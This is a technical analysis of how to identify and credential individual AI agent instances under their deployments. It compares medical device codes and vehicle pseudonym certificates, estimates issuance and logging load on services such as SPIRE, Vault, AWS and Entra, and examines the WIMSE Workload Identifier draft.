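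FDA had also proposed to exempt non-prescription devices sold in shops. Critics objected that availability in shops had little to do with risk, and FDA agreed, since shops sell automatic defibrillators. It narrowed the exemption to class I devices with a retail barcode. It would be easy to make a similar mistake with agents by requiring instance identifiers for agents that companies build for themselves but not for off-the-shelf products, even though an off-the-shelf support agent may be able to pay refunds.

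FDA estimated that the requirements would cost domestic companies $85.7 million a year over ten years, in 2012 dollars, with a range of $48.8 million to $122.5 million. It expected faster identification of faulty devices and better-targeted recalls, but put no dollar value on these benefits. So the estimate doesn't show whether the finer half of the code is worth its cost. FDA phased in the requirements over seven years to spread the cost.

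Requiring more detail where the risk is higher also makes sense for agents, but FDA can assign a risk class to a device because each model has a defined use. Two customers may give the same class of agent different permissions, so whether to require instance identifiers has to be decided for each deployment. An agent can also move out of the low-risk group during a session, for example if the operator adds a refund tool.

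The device code also has no part for the organisation using the device, whereas an agent's identifier needs one for the deployment.

Operators could, however, borrow the lot number. A factory makes all the devices in a lot under the same conditions. The nearest equivalent for agents is the set of instances that ran under the same version of a deployment's instructions and tools. If the airline changes its refund instructions on Tuesday and reverses the change on Thursday, the deployment identifier stays the same. Logging a version number for the configuration beside the instance identifier would let an investigator pick out the instances from those two days, even if the airline didn't record exactly when it made each change.

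### Vehicles: many names for one car

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio lets cars warn each other of a collision. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and other details up to ten times a second and signs the messages so that other cars can trust them. The US Department of Transportation proposed in January 2017 to require the technology in new light vehicles. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the credential system that a group of carmakers developed with the department.

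Brecht and colleagues' design gives each car many pseudonym certificates, which are signed credentials that contain a public key but nothing that identifies the car or its owner. If each car had only one certificate, anybody with enough roadside receivers could follow it from home to work, and if all cars shared one, nobody could shut out a single faulty car. A car gets at least 20 certificates for each week and switches among them, for example every five minutes. At 20 a week, 300 million cars would need about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest existing system Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion.

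An earlier trial used a new certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 per car. For 300 million cars, this would have meant about 32 trillion certificates a year, and more than 95% would have gone unused because the average commuter drives for less than an hour a day. Making 20 certificates valid at once avoids this waste, but it lets an attacker who takes over one car pose as 20.

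Revocation has to cancel all of a car's certificates without a list that links them beforehand. The system prepares for this when it issues them:

1. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, each choose a secret random number, or seed, for the car.
2. Each authority computes a new seed every week from the previous one, s(i) = H(s(i − 1)), where H is a hash function. Anyone with this week's seed can compute next week's, but working backwards is infeasible. (The authority's own ID also goes into the hash.)
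3. From the weekly seed, each authority derives a different value for each of the car's certificates.
4. The certificate issuer combines the two authorities' values with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation, and puts the result in the certificate. To anyone without the seeds, the results look unrelated.

To revoke a car, the system publishes its two seeds for the current week. Every other car uses them to calculate the linkage values of the revoked car's certificates for that week and all later weeks, and ignores messages signed with those certificates. The car's earlier certificates stay unlinkable because nobody can run the hash backwards. From that week on, anyone with the published list can recognise the revoked car if it keeps broadcasting, but cars that aren't on the list keep their privacy.

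A list of 10,000 revoked cars takes up about 400 kilobytes. Listing three years of certificates for the same cars individually, at 8 bytes each, would take about 250 megabytes.

Brecht and colleagues also divide the work so that no single organisation can track a car. The registration authority knows which car asked for certificates but can't read them, because the issuer encrypts them for the car. The issuer knows what is in each certificate but not which car receives it, because the registration authority mixes requests from many cars before passing them on. When investigators want to revoke a car, the registration authority blocks it from getting new certificates and gives the investigators pointers to the car's seeds without disclosing its permanent enrolment certificate. This protection fails if the organisations share their records, so the design requires separate operators.

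Investigators may also need to know whether two complaints concern the same car. They can ask a linkage authority, which can answer just yes or no. A similar independent body could help with the earlier example of an agent that spams many websites while showing each a different identifier. It could confirm that the complaints concern the same agent without giving the websites an identifier they could use to track it.

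Most agents would not need the published seeds, however. Brecht and colleagues note that a system can do without a revocation list if cars have to request new certificates often, because it can refuse to issue them to a faulty car. They reject this approach because a car may go a long time without a connection. An agent that calls online services is connected whenever it works, so its operator can give it credentials that last minutes and stop renewing them if it is faulty. The number of identifiers isn't an obstacle either, since the support fleet's 73 million sessions a year would need about as many identifiers as 70,000 cars.

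Copying is a bigger problem for software agents than for cars. The vehicle system enrols each car in a secure setting and assumes that secure hardware protects its private keys, so copying a car's software doesn't give an attacker a second enrolled car. Software agents can be copied without this restriction. A deployment with an unlimited supply of unlinkable identifiers could appear to a website as thousands of unrelated visitors, so a limit on requests per visitor would not restrict its total requests. To prevent this, either the issuer has to cap the number of identifiers, as the vehicle system does, or the website has to see the deployment's name as well.

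The vehicle design doesn't handle branching, because a car can't split in two the way a conversation can. If both branches of an agent kept the same seed, revoking one would revoke the other. An issuer could instead give each branch its own seed by hashing the parent's current seed with a branch number. Publishing one branch's seed would then revoke only that branch and its descendants, which is right if the hostile email arrived after the split. If the email arrived before the split, the issuer would have to publish the parent's seed from that moment, and every service would have to derive the seeds of all later branches.

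## The load of issuing, renewing and logging identifiers

The load of naming every instance depends mostly on what the operator does with the name. The operator may only write the name in its log, or it may also issue a credential for the name, so that receiving services can check who is using it, or create a record in a directory, the database where an organisation keeps its list of users and applications. For the support fleet, logging names adds very little load and issuing credentials adds a moderate amount. Creating a directory record for every session would exceed Amazon's default limits unless the operator deleted old records promptly, and it would exceed Microsoft's even then.

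### Names in the log

A UUID, a common format for unique identifiers, is 36 characters long. If the fleet adds one to each of its 8 million tool calls, the log grows by 288 megabytes a day, or about 105 gigabytes a year. If the rest of each entry takes a kilobyte, a day's log is 8 gigabytes and the identifiers add less than 4%. Compression raises that share, because the repeated text in log lines compresses better than a UUID, which is mostly random. Even if compression shrank everything else tenfold and left the identifiers at full size, they would add only about a third to the compressed log.

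Logging whole credentials takes more space. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a signed token for agents whose simplest form is 356 bytes, which would come to 2.8 gigabytes a day for the fleet. A token that has passed through five delegations is 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes, or 18 to 20 gigabytes a day. Anyone who read the log could also use any token that hadn't expired. It is therefore better for an operator to log only the identifier.

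The number of distinct values is harder to handle. The fleet creates 200,000 new session identifiers a day, or 73 million a year, but has only 100 deployment names. An index, which lets a database find entries without reading all of them, has to hold every distinct value. An index of deployment names stays in memory, but an index of session identifiers grows every day. Because UUIDs are usually random, consecutive entries are also written to different parts of the index.

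The load on metrics systems is greater. These systems store numbers over time, such as tool calls per minute, and keep a separate series for each combination of labels. If the fleet labels its calls by deployment and by tool, and there are ten tools, it has at most 1,000 series. If the operator adds the session identifier as a label and a typical session uses four tools, the system gains 800,000 series a day, each with at most about 15 one-minute readings. Many metrics systems keep active series in memory, and vendors commonly charge by the number of series, so one extra label can multiply the bill by hundreds.

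The operator can avoid this by leaving the identifier out of the metrics and keeping a table that lists each session with its deployment, start time and end time. At 150 bytes a row, the table grows by 30 megabytes a day. An investigator who has a session identifier can look up the session's times and search only those 15 minutes of the log, about 83 megabytes instead of 8 gigabytes. The table also records which deployment each instance belonged to.

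Under this arrangement, a graph for the whole deployment may barely change when one hijacked conversation suddenly makes a thousand calls. To catch the spike, the operator has to run a program that counts each session's calls in the log and raises an alarm above some threshold.

### Counting credentials

The number of credentials that an operator issues in a day is

N = n × h × ⌈T ÷ τ⌉

where n is the number of names in use that day, h is the number of machines that hold their own credential for each name, T is how long each name is in use during the day, and τ is the time between renewals. The brackets mean rounding up, since a 15-minute session on hourly credentials still needs one.

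Hourly renewal is a realistic starting point. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, from SPIFFE's host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes the aim of delivering new keys and certificates to every workload every hour. Giving each of the 100 deployments a new credential every hour takes 100 × 24, or 2,400, credentials a day. One credential per session takes 200,000 a day, about 2.3 a second. If session credentials last only five minutes, the fleet needs 600,000 a day, assuming each one starts exactly when the last expires. In practice software renews early, because a call with an expired credential fails. Renewing halfway through each credential's life doubles the count to 1.2 million.

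The large increase from 2,400 to 200,000 credentials a day assumes that all 50 replicas share one credential per deployment. If each replica holds its own, the deployment design needs 100 × 50 × 24, or 120,000 a day, and moving to one credential per session adds only two thirds to that. Requesting credentials only when a replica needs them would not help much. Each pairing of a replica with a deployment handles about 67 tool calls an hour, so nearly every replica would need a credential for nearly every deployment.

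Uber ran into this multiplication with SPIRE, the main software that implements SPIFFE, which it uses on more than 250,000 machines. It often registered a workload's name for every machine in a group, partly so that the name would be ready wherever the workload started. Each machine then cached certificates for the whole group, sometimes thousands of them. Uber's engineers limited the size of the cache and had it drop the least recently used certificates. They could then register about 2.5 times as many workloads per group, and the drop in signing requests cut CPU use by 40%.

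Sharing also weakens security. Uber's engineers ruled out putting every identity on every machine partly because an attacker who took over one machine would gain all of them. A middle option is to send each customer's conversations to only five of the 50 replicas. This would reduce the count from 120,000 to 12,000 a day, and an attacker who took over one replica would get the credentials of about ten customers instead of 100.

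Session credentials raise the same question of sharing, because a conversation moves between replicas. If a customer sends ten messages and each goes to a random replica, about nine different replicas handle the conversation. Either those replicas share the session's key, or each requests its own credential and the total reaches 1.8 million credentials a day.

| Design | Credentials a day | Average per second |
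| --- | --- | --- |
| Per deployment, hourly, shared by all replicas | 2,400 | 0.03 |
| Per deployment, hourly, separate for each replica | 120,000 | 1.4 |
| Per session, shared by all replicas | 200,000 | 2.3 |
| Per session, five minutes, no overlap | 600,000 | 6.9 |
| Per session, five minutes, renewed halfway | 1,200,000 | 13.9 |
| Per session, separate for each replica it touches | 1,800,000 | 21 |
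| Per tool call | 8,000,000 | 93 |

### Signing speed and issuing speed

Signing and checking tokens takes little processor time. Prakash found that creating a signed token on an Apple M3 Max laptop takes an average of 0.018 milliseconds in the programming language Rust and 0.086 in Python. At the Python speed, creating 1.8 million tokens takes less than three minutes of processor time. Checking a token takes 0.189 milliseconds in Python, so checking one on each of the fleet's 8 million calls would use about 25 minutes of processor time a day, spread over all the receiving services.

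Besides signing identifiers, an issuing service has to authenticate the requester, check what the requester is allowed to have, and usually write a record to disk. HashiCorp's *Understanding Vault performance* gives measurements for Vault, the company's product for storing secrets and issuing certificates. With one simulated user, issuing a certificate took about 560 milliseconds. At around 25 simultaneous users, latency began to rise sharply and the number of certificates issued per second stopped growing.

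HashiCorp's own results give some reason to doubt its explanation that certificate work is slow because it needs heavier computation. Changing the signature algorithm made little difference to certificate latency, whereas in its tests of SSH signing (SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote machines), ED25519 handled twice as many users as RSA before slowing down. If computation took up most of the 560 milliseconds, the algorithm should have mattered for certificates too. Storage, logging or the network may account for more of that time. HashiCorp also warns that the figures are for planning and aren't universal limits.

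As a rough estimate from these results, 2.3 requests a second at 560 milliseconds each keep about 1.3 requests in progress at any time, far below 25. Five-minute credentials that the software renews halfway through their lifetime keep about eight in progress, and a separate credential for each replica keeps about 12. If the busiest hour had four times the average traffic, separate credentials for each replica would reach 47 and pass the point where Vault slowed down. One credential per tool call would pass that point on an average day.

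SPIRE splits the work between a central server, which signs certificates, and a helper program on each machine, which hands them to the software running there. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents.) *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes two checks that come before a program gets its certificate. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or with a security chip. When a program asks for its certificate, the helper identifies the program by querying the operating system or Kubernetes.

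SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* gives sizing guidance for up to 10,000 workloads on 5,000 machines. If the fleet's 50 replicas run on 50 machines, 100 deployment names fall within its guidance for 100 workloads and 100 machines, which is two servers with two processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory each. Naming each running session, about 2,080 at a time, puts the fleet between the figures for 1,000 and 10,000 workloads. At 100 machines, the guidance is two 16-core servers for 1,000 workloads and four for 10,000. Session names therefore need eight to 16 times as many cores as deployment names, though this is still a small cluster for a business that makes 8 million tool calls a day.

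SPIFFE's figures are order-of-magnitude guidance from a test environment, and they leave out the database, which SPIFFE has found to be the biggest bottleneck. Every helper contacts the server every five seconds to check what it may issue, and the resulting queries are a relatively heavy load. The fleet's 50 machines would cause only ten such checks a second. Per-session names would also mean adding or removing 400,000 registrations a day, or 4.6 a second. SPIFFE lists frequent registration changes as a factor in sizing, but its figures don't show their effect.

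Some SPIFFE installations are much larger. CNCF (2022) published endorsements from users including ByteDance, which uses SPIFFE for hundreds of thousands of workloads, and a Hewlett Packard Enterprise team whose supercomputers each have tens of thousands of nodes. However, endorsements are weaker evidence of capacity than load tests, and a service that runs for months needs far fewer new registrations than a stream of 15-minute conversations.

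The harder problem for the support fleet is that SPIRE recognises programs, so the helper can't tell apart two conversations in the same replica. The operator would have to run each session in a separate process or container to give it its own SPIRE certificate. Otherwise the platform itself has to vouch for each session, for instance with the signed grants described in a later section, which need no key for each agent.

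### Are certificates too slow for short-lived agents?

Prakash rejects SPIFFE for agents partly because he considers it too slow. He writes that the latency of issuing X.509 certificates, the standard format that SPIRE uses, is "incompatible with ephemeral agent creation". He gives no measurement or citation for this, and he tests his protocol against ordinary signed tokens and against no authentication, but not against SPIRE.

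The credential format isn't what makes issuance slow. Signing a certificate takes the same kind of cryptographic operation as signing Prakash's token, which his laptop did in a fraction of a millisecond. Certificates have one advantage because, according to SPIFFE, SPIRE can prepare X.509 certificates ahead of time but has to sign JWTs, the format of Prakash's simplest tokens, at the moment of use. Segat says SPIRE solves the problem of getting credentials to ephemeral workloads, and Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and the related WIMSE standards as the most mature option for authenticating agents.

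Prakash's worry still has some basis. Preparing a certificate in advance requires knowing its name, and each new session has a new name. The operator must register that name, the helper may not receive it until its next five-second check, and only then can the agent get a certificate. That is too slow for an agent that runs for two seconds. Uber's engineers registered names for whole groups of machines to keep such delays short.

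Whether the delay matters depends on how long the agent runs and when it needs the certificate. In Prakash's test of one agent delegating to another, the exchange took 2.7 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent running the language model. Waiting 560 milliseconds for a Vault certificate would add about 20% to that, but only 0.06% to a 15-minute support session. An agent also has to run the model before it can call a tool, and the fastest model call in the test took 833 milliseconds. If the platform requests the certificate when it starts the agent, the certificate will therefore usually arrive before the agent needs it, unless many agents start at once.

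Prakash's own design is fast because it involves no server, which also means that nobody independently verifies which machine or program holds a key. When an agent starts a short-lived helper, the agent itself generates the helper's key pair and signs a token that gives the helper narrower permissions and expires within minutes. The helper's identifier is its public key, so it can't change keys without changing its identity, which McGuinness's proposal would forbid.

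Prakash's claim therefore seems right for agents that run for a few seconds and need a newly registered certificate immediately, but wrong as a general objection. He says SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than his protocol for long-running workloads.

### Ten thousand agents at once

Average load figures don't show bursts of demand. A company might start 10,000 agents at nine in the morning to go through the previous day's invoices. If the agents share a deployment credential, the operator needs only one, or one per machine. If each agent has its own credential, the time it takes to start them all depends on the issuing service's limits.

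AgentCore is the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for running agents. *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists default limits of 20 new workload identities (here, stored records) a second for each account, and 200 access tokens a second. AWS says its general service for temporary credentials, the Security Token Service (STS), has a default quota of 600 requests a second for each account and region.

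| Step | Speed or default limit | Time for 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing tokens on one laptop, in Python | 0.086 milliseconds each | 0.9 seconds |
| AWS STS credentials | 600 a second | 17 seconds |
| AgentCore access tokens | 200 a second | 50 seconds |
| Vault certificates | perhaps 45 a second | nearly 4 minutes |
| Starting AgentCore sessions | 25 a second | nearly 7 minutes |
| Creating AgentCore workload identities | 20 a second | more than 8 minutes |

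The Vault rate is an estimate from HashiCorp's results. If 25 users each requested a new certificate as soon as the last one arrived, and each certificate still took 560 milliseconds, Vault would issue about 45 a second. Latency was already rising by that point.

AgentCore can issue tokens eight times as fast as it can start the sessions that use them, so issuing them would not slow the burst. Only creating a new stored identity for each agent takes longer than starting the agent. The burst would exceed the limit on active sessions anyway, which by default is 5,000 per account in AWS's two largest US regions and 2,500 elsewhere. AWS will consider raising all of these limits on request.

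Other services allow less. AWS's *Quotas and limits in IAM Identity Center*, which covers Amazon's sign-on service for a company's employees, lists a default limit of 10, apparently per second, for one type of token request. At that rate the burst would take about 17 minutes. The limit would cover the support fleet's average of 2.3 sessions a second but not an afternoon peak of five times that. A March 2025 version of Microsoft's *Service limits and restrictions*, which covers its sign-in service for a company's customers, allows 200 requests a second in total but only 20 from one IP address. A platform whose replicas all reach the internet through one address would need more than eight minutes for the burst instead of 50 seconds.

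The software can handle more requests than these limits allow. Authrim's *Token Exchange Load Test*, a small project's test of its own authorization server, found it stable up to 2,500 requests a second, which would clear the burst in four seconds. The server did worse at 2,000 requests a second than at 2,500 because the components that hold its data had only just started, as they would have when a nine o'clock burst arrived.

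When customers exceed the STS quota, AWS advises them to cache credentials and make them last longer. This reduces the load, but anyone who steals a credential can then use it for longer. The shortest credentials STS issues for a role (a set of permissions that software can temporarily take on) last 15 minutes, so the five-minute rows in the earlier table are impossible with STS. One 15-minute credential would cover an average support session, and any session longer than 15 minutes would need a second.

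### Keys and revocation

Session keys take up little space. An Ed25519 private key is 32 bytes, so the keys for 2,080 running sessions would total about 67 kilobytes. But replicas that share a conversation's key have to fetch it from somewhere, and if the platform stores keys in the same database as the conversations, anyone who can read the database can impersonate every running session. A secrets store is safer and can handle the traffic. The fleet would write 2.3 keys a second and, at ten messages per session, read about 23 a second, whereas HashiCorp measured thousands of reads a second for one-kilobyte secrets. That test had audit logging off, so a store that records each access would be somewhat slower.

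Revocation lists stay short when credentials expire quickly, because an expired credential can come off the list. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one session in 200 reads a page with hostile instructions, and the operator revokes all 1,000 affected sessions each day. The list then holds about ten entries at a time with 15-minute credentials, about 1,000 with day-long credentials, and about 365,000 with year-long credentials.

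Checking the revocation list creates the larger load. If every receiving service asks the authorization server about every call, the server gets 93 extra requests a second, as many as if it issued a credential for every call. A service can instead download the list once a minute and check it locally, but then a hijacked agent may keep working for up to a minute after it is revoked. Prakash's protocol mostly avoids revocation by using tokens that expire in under an hour. An attacker who hijacked a 15-minute support session could finish it on one such token.

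Revoking many credentials at once is riskier than revoking one. In HashiCorp's tests, every certificate operation succeeded with fewer than 100 simultaneous users. Beyond that, revocations began to time out, and more failed as the number approached 200. If an operator found a defect in the agent's new version and sent 2,080 revocations at once, some might fail. It would do better to revoke the 100 deployment credentials, or to refuse renewals if the session credentials last only minutes.

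An authorization server may also keep each open session in memory. For Keycloak, a widely used open-source server, the recommended allowance is an extra 500 megabytes per server process for every 100,000 active sessions in a three-node cluster, and this has been tested up to 200,000 sessions. The fleet's 2,080 running sessions would need about 10 megabytes per process. If the server kept each session open for a day after it began, it would hold 200,000 sessions, the tested limit, and need a gigabyte per process. Keycloak's figures are for people who each log in to one application, so agents that connect to several services would need more memory.

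### Directory records that outlive the agent

A credential expires on its own, but a directory record stays until someone deletes it. AWS allows 1,000 roles per account by default and up to 10,000 on request, a maximum raised from 5,000 in May (AWS, 2026). The fleet's 100 deployments could easily have one role each, but creating one for every session would use up the default limit in about seven minutes. Even if each role were deleted as soon as its session ended, about 2,080 would exist at any time, which is over the default limit but under 10,000.

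AgentCore's default limit is higher, at 11,000 workload identities in each region. The fleet would reach that limit in 79 minutes if it deleted nothing, but could stay well below it by deleting each identity when its session ended. The resulting 2.3 creations and 2.3 deletions a second would also be within the limit of 20 a second for each operation. Most operators have no reason to do this, because STS lets software attach a name of up to 64 characters each time it assumes a role. A session's UUID fits within that length, and using it as the name leaves no record to clean up.

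Microsoft Entra, the directory many companies use for employee accounts, now has a type of record for agents called an agent identity. By default, an organisation with a verified domain name can have 300,000 directory objects, including users and groups, and agent identities can take up at most 95% of that quota, or 285,000. If each session got its own agent identity, the support fleet would reach that limit in 34 hours.

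Deletion doesn't free the space at once. Microsoft keeps deleted objects for 30 days so that they can be restored. Entra Diff's *Managed Identities Faq* (2026), a machine-written summary of a change to Microsoft's documentation, reports that these objects still count towards the organisation's quota, and that Microsoft blocks new managed identities (another kind of software record) when usage would reach 98%. If the same applies to agent identities, which draw on the same quota, the fleet would accumulate 6 million objects in 30 days, about 20 times the default allowance. To stay within the allowance, the fleet would have to create fewer than 9,500 identities a day, enough for about one session in 20.

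Microsoft sets a tighter limit for agent platforms it doesn't own, which can create only 250 agent identities per blueprint under their own authority. The fleet's sessions would use those up in under two minutes. Its 100 deployments would fit, but a platform with 300 customers would need a second blueprint.

New records may also take a moment to become usable. Microsoft warns that a program that creates a blueprint and immediately uses it to create an agent identity may get an error that the blueprint doesn't exist. It advises developers to retry, waiting longer after each failure. The delay would hardly matter for a deployment that an administrator sets up once, but it could hold up a conversation with a customer.

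Some records remain even after a deliberate clean-up. An agent in Entra can have its own user account, for example so that it can use software designed for people. When an administrator deletes the agent identity, the user account stays in the directory until the administrator removes it separately. Nobody can sign in with it, but it doesn't show as disabled or deleted. If each session had its own account, the fleet would leave behind 200,000 accounts a day.

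Deleting records quickly also makes old logs harder to read. Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, and an action by an agent identity appears as the action of an ordinary application. Microsoft advises taking the object's ID from the log and looking it up in the directory. Once the record has been permanently deleted, that lookup will find nothing, and the investigator will have to ask the operator what the ID referred to. An operator with the table of sessions described earlier could answer from a single row, as long as it had recorded the object's ID there.

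## Identifier formats that place an instance under a deployment

If an operator puts the deployment's name inside the instance's identifier, the investigator can skip part of that lookup. The log entry still shows whose agent made the call, even if someone later deletes every record of the session.

Chan and colleagues' 2024 design comes close to placing an instance under a deployment. It uses the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, so a log might contain `support-agent-3.2:af3e86cb`. The first half identifies an agent class, so identifiers for the airline's conversations and a hotel's begin the same way if both use that agent. The string also doesn't show who issued it, and two vendors could sell a support-agent-3.2. A name that looks like a web address can solve both problems because it starts with the trust domain and has room for several levels after it.

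### The Workload Identifier draft

*Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) defines an identifier format that places an instance under a deployment. It was written for WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity across systems. SPIFFE names already fit the format, and the draft adds a second kind of name that begins with `wimse://`.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that its authors can change or replace at any time. Drafts expire after six months at most, and the July 2026 version expires on 7 January 2027. At the IETF's July meeting, Rosomakho asked the group to begin its last call, the final round of review before a document leaves the group. A chair replied that the draft needed more reviewers.

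In the July version, a workload is software that runs for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". The issuer, which assigns names for the trust domain, decides how finely to divide them. An identifier may refer to a logical workload, meaning a whole group of instances, or to one instance. Instances may share an identifier when the intention is to treat them as the same workload "for the purpose of authentication, authorization, and auditing". Rosomakho and Salowey give four examples of what the path can contain:

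| What the path contains | Example |
| --- | --- |
| An opaque value | `spiffe://prod.trust.domain/89a6ec51-f877-44c0-9501-b213597f2d1d` |
| An application's role | `spiffe://prod.trust.domain/ns/prod-01/sa/foo-service` |
| One instance of that role | `spiffe://prod.trust.domain/ns/prod-01/sa/foo-service/iid-1f814646-…` (93 characters in full) |
| The specific code for a role | `spiffe://prod.trust.domain/foo-service/sha256/c4dbb1a0…` (64 characters in full) |

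Only the issuer can interpret an opaque value. The role is the nearest equivalent to a deployment. `ns` and `sa` follow a Kubernetes convention and stand for a namespace (a section of the cluster) and a service account (an account for software). The third example adds one segment to the second, so a single string identifies both the deployment and the instance.

The last example contains a hash, a value computed from the code that changes whenever the code does. For the support fleet, this would identify roughly the agent class and version. The hash would stay the same if the airline changed refund instructions stored outside the code. An operator could hash the instructions as well and get something like the lot number on a medical device. But the agent's identifier would then change with every edit, and every receiving service would have to update its permission list.

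Rosomakho and Salowey do not allow an identifier to carry extra details after a question mark or hash sign, as a web address can, so `support/airline?instance=1234` is invalid. The instance's name has to go in the path or outside the identifier. Length isn't a constraint, since software has to accept identifiers of at least 2,048 bytes.

Short numbers are a bad choice for identifying instances because the support fleet would use up every four-digit number in 72 minutes. Issuers should not give one workload's identifier to another, and receivers should be suspicious of unexpected reuse.

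According to the draft's changelog, the March 2026 version clarified the separation between specific instances and logical workloads. In that version, Rosomakho and Salowey still defined a workload as "an independently addressable and executable software entity". That definition fits a process or container better than a conversation that moves from one replica to another. The July definition no longer requires a workload to be addressable, so a conversation can arguably count as a workload.

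### How an instance loses its deployment's permissions

Suppose the platform identifies the airline's deployment as `wimse://agents.example.com/support/airline`, and the airline's booking service has that string on its permission list. The platform then starts giving every session its own identifier, such as `wimse://agents.example.com/support/airline/instance/1234`. Anyone reading the log can see that this is one of the airline's agents, but the booking service finds no match for the new string on its list and refuses the request.

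The refusal is correct under the July version, which requires receivers to compare and authorise the complete URI (the whole name, from `wimse://` to the end), not just one part such as the path. The March version had no explicit rule on complete comparison and only warned that identical paths in different trust domains refer to different workloads. The July rule seems mainly aimed at services that ignore the trust domain, since an attacker could set up its own domain and issue the path `support/airline` there. But it also prevents a service from ignoring the end of the path.

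Both versions also advise receivers against matching prefixes or wildcards unless a policy explicitly specifies it. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that treating everything under `spiffe://example.org/ns/db/` as equivalent may lead to incorrect authorisation. That path might contain a database server and a program that only makes backups, and the two should not have the same access.

One example identifier in the WIMSE draft is `wimse://trust.example.com/service/payment/instance/1234`. Each trust domain decides how to structure the path, and the specification doesn't define what the path means, so one company might use "instance" for a conversation and another for a virtual machine. Without knowing the issuer's conventions, a receiving service can't conclude that 1234 is a copy of the payment service or that it should have the payment service's permissions.

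A developer who sees the refusals might make the booking service accept any identifier that starts with `wimse://agents.example.com/support/airline`. That rule would also accept `support/airline-test/instance/9`. Adding a slash to the end of the prefix fixes this, but the service would still accept matching identifiers created later. If the platform later runs a trial agent as `support/airline/experiments/7`, that agent can change bookings even though nobody at the airline decided that it should.

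### Restoring the permissions

The booking service could keep exact matching and list every instance, but there are better ways to do it. An average customer in the fleet has 2,000 sessions a day, so the service would add and remove 2,000 entries daily, and each new entry would have to arrive before the session's first call.

An explicit prefix policy is the smallest change. The booking service accepts any identifier that consists of `wimse://agents.example.com/support/airline/instance/` followed by exactly one more segment. This still checks the whole string, including the trust domain, so it appears compatible with the rule on complete comparison. The service can also block a hijacked conversation by adding the conversation's full identifier to a separate list that it checks first. However, the platform can no longer rearrange its paths freely, because other companies' access rules depend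 on them. Every receiving service also needs software that can apply such a pattern and administrators who understand what it covers.

Another way is to state the deployment in a separate claim, a labelled field inside the signed credential, and leave it out of the instance's identifier. Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant takes this approach. The agent's identifier is opaque, and receiving services must not parse it or match patterns in it. A policy about one agent uses an exact match. Other policies use credential fields for properties such as the agent's namespace, groups and roles, and each service keeps its own table of which permissions each property grants. If the platform moves an agent to another group, the group field changes and the identifier stays the same.

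Claims help only services that read them, and Carleton notes that some services can evaluate only a credential's subject (the identifier) and its intended recipient. An ordinary SPIFFE certificate is also a poor fit because it has one name and no standard field for a deployment. Carleton's section on properties is still mostly a placeholder, so two platforms that adopted the draft today might describe the same deployment differently.

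Finally, all the airline's instances can share the identifier `wimse://agents.example.com/support/airline`, and the platform can send the session's number in a separate field for the booking service to log. The permission list then doesn't change, and the platform needs only the deployment's credential. It's not clear that the Workload Identifier draft is meant to cover this case. One passage allows a shared identifier when instances count as the same workload for authentication, authorisation and auditing, but here the operator wants to tell them apart for auditing. However, another passage requires only that the instances represent the same logical workload, and the draft doesn't forbid an extra field in the log.

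As with any number sent under a shared key, nobody outside the platform can verify the logged field. The field can also be wrong if the language model writes its own session number into each request, because a malicious email could get it to write a different one. For much the same reason, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft discussed below, forbids the model any access to the agent's credentials. *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (Bu, 2026), a message to the WIMSE mailing list, suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and putting the credentials behind another component that can reject the model's requests. That component should also fill in the session number.

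| What the booking service matches | Entries on its permission list | Who vouches for the instance | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each instance's identifier, exactly | 2,000 new ones a day | Issuer, in the credential | Constant updates |
| The deployment's prefix, under an explicit policy | 1 | Issuer, in the credential | Platform has to keep its paths fixed |
| A deployment claim, exactly | 1 | Issuer, in the credential | Service has to read the claim |
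| A shared identifier, exactly | 1 | Platform, in an unsigned field | Nobody outside can verify the instance |

When one organisation runs both the agents and the services they call, the shared identifier with a logged field is usually enough, because the investigator already trusts the platform's records. A prefix policy also works best within one organisation, where the people who choose the paths can talk to those who write the access rules. The deployment claim suits services at other companies, which can use a signed identifier to cut off one instance without knowing how the platform organises its paths.

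### Descriptive and opaque paths

An investigator who finds `support/airline/instance/…` in a log knows which customer's agent to ask about. If the log shows `spiffe://prod.trust.domain/89a6ec51-…`, the investigator learns only which trust domain issued the identifier and has to ask the issuer for the rest, which works if the issuer kept a record. Yaron Sheffer, in a June 2026 review of the agent draft that Bu's message reproduces, writes that a retired agent's identifier needs to "remain referenceable for forensic and audit purposes". He asks how long, and in what registry, an operator should keep it. This matters most for opaque identifiers, which are useless to an outsider once the registry is gone.

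But everyone who receives a descriptive identifier can read it. A payment company that the support agent calls would learn that the airline uses this platform, and might learn more from a path such as `support/airline/layoffs-hotline`. Consecutive numbers also reveal how much business a platform does. If the platform numbered its sessions in order, a service that received two requests an hour apart could subtract one number from the other to find that the platform handles about 8,300 sessions an hour.

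Rosomakho and Salowey have become more accepting of descriptive paths. In March they advised issuers to make paths "minimally descriptive" where possible. In July they wrote that descriptive paths "may be useful for auditing, authorization, and operations", and asked those who use them to weigh what the paths disclose. In their slides for the July meeting, they list this change as softening the draft's considerations on disclosure.

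Descriptive paths also go out of date. If the airline merges its support and sales teams, `support/airline` becomes misleading, but correcting it would give the agent a new identifier and break every permission that refers to the old one. Carleton avoids this with a separate display name that can change freely and that no service may use for authorisation or attribution.

Even when the path is opaque, the trust domain in front of it is readable. Carleton requires each platform to use a separate issuer for each customer, and gives the example identifier `wimse://acme.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e`. Outsiders can't interpret `7f3d9a2e`, but they can read the customer's name, `acme`, in the trust domain. In effect, Carleton moves the customer level from the path into the trust domain. This improves security because the authorization server checks once, when it issues a token, that the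 trust domain belongs to the right customer. A customer that wanted to conceal its use of the platform would need a trust domain that didn't include its name.

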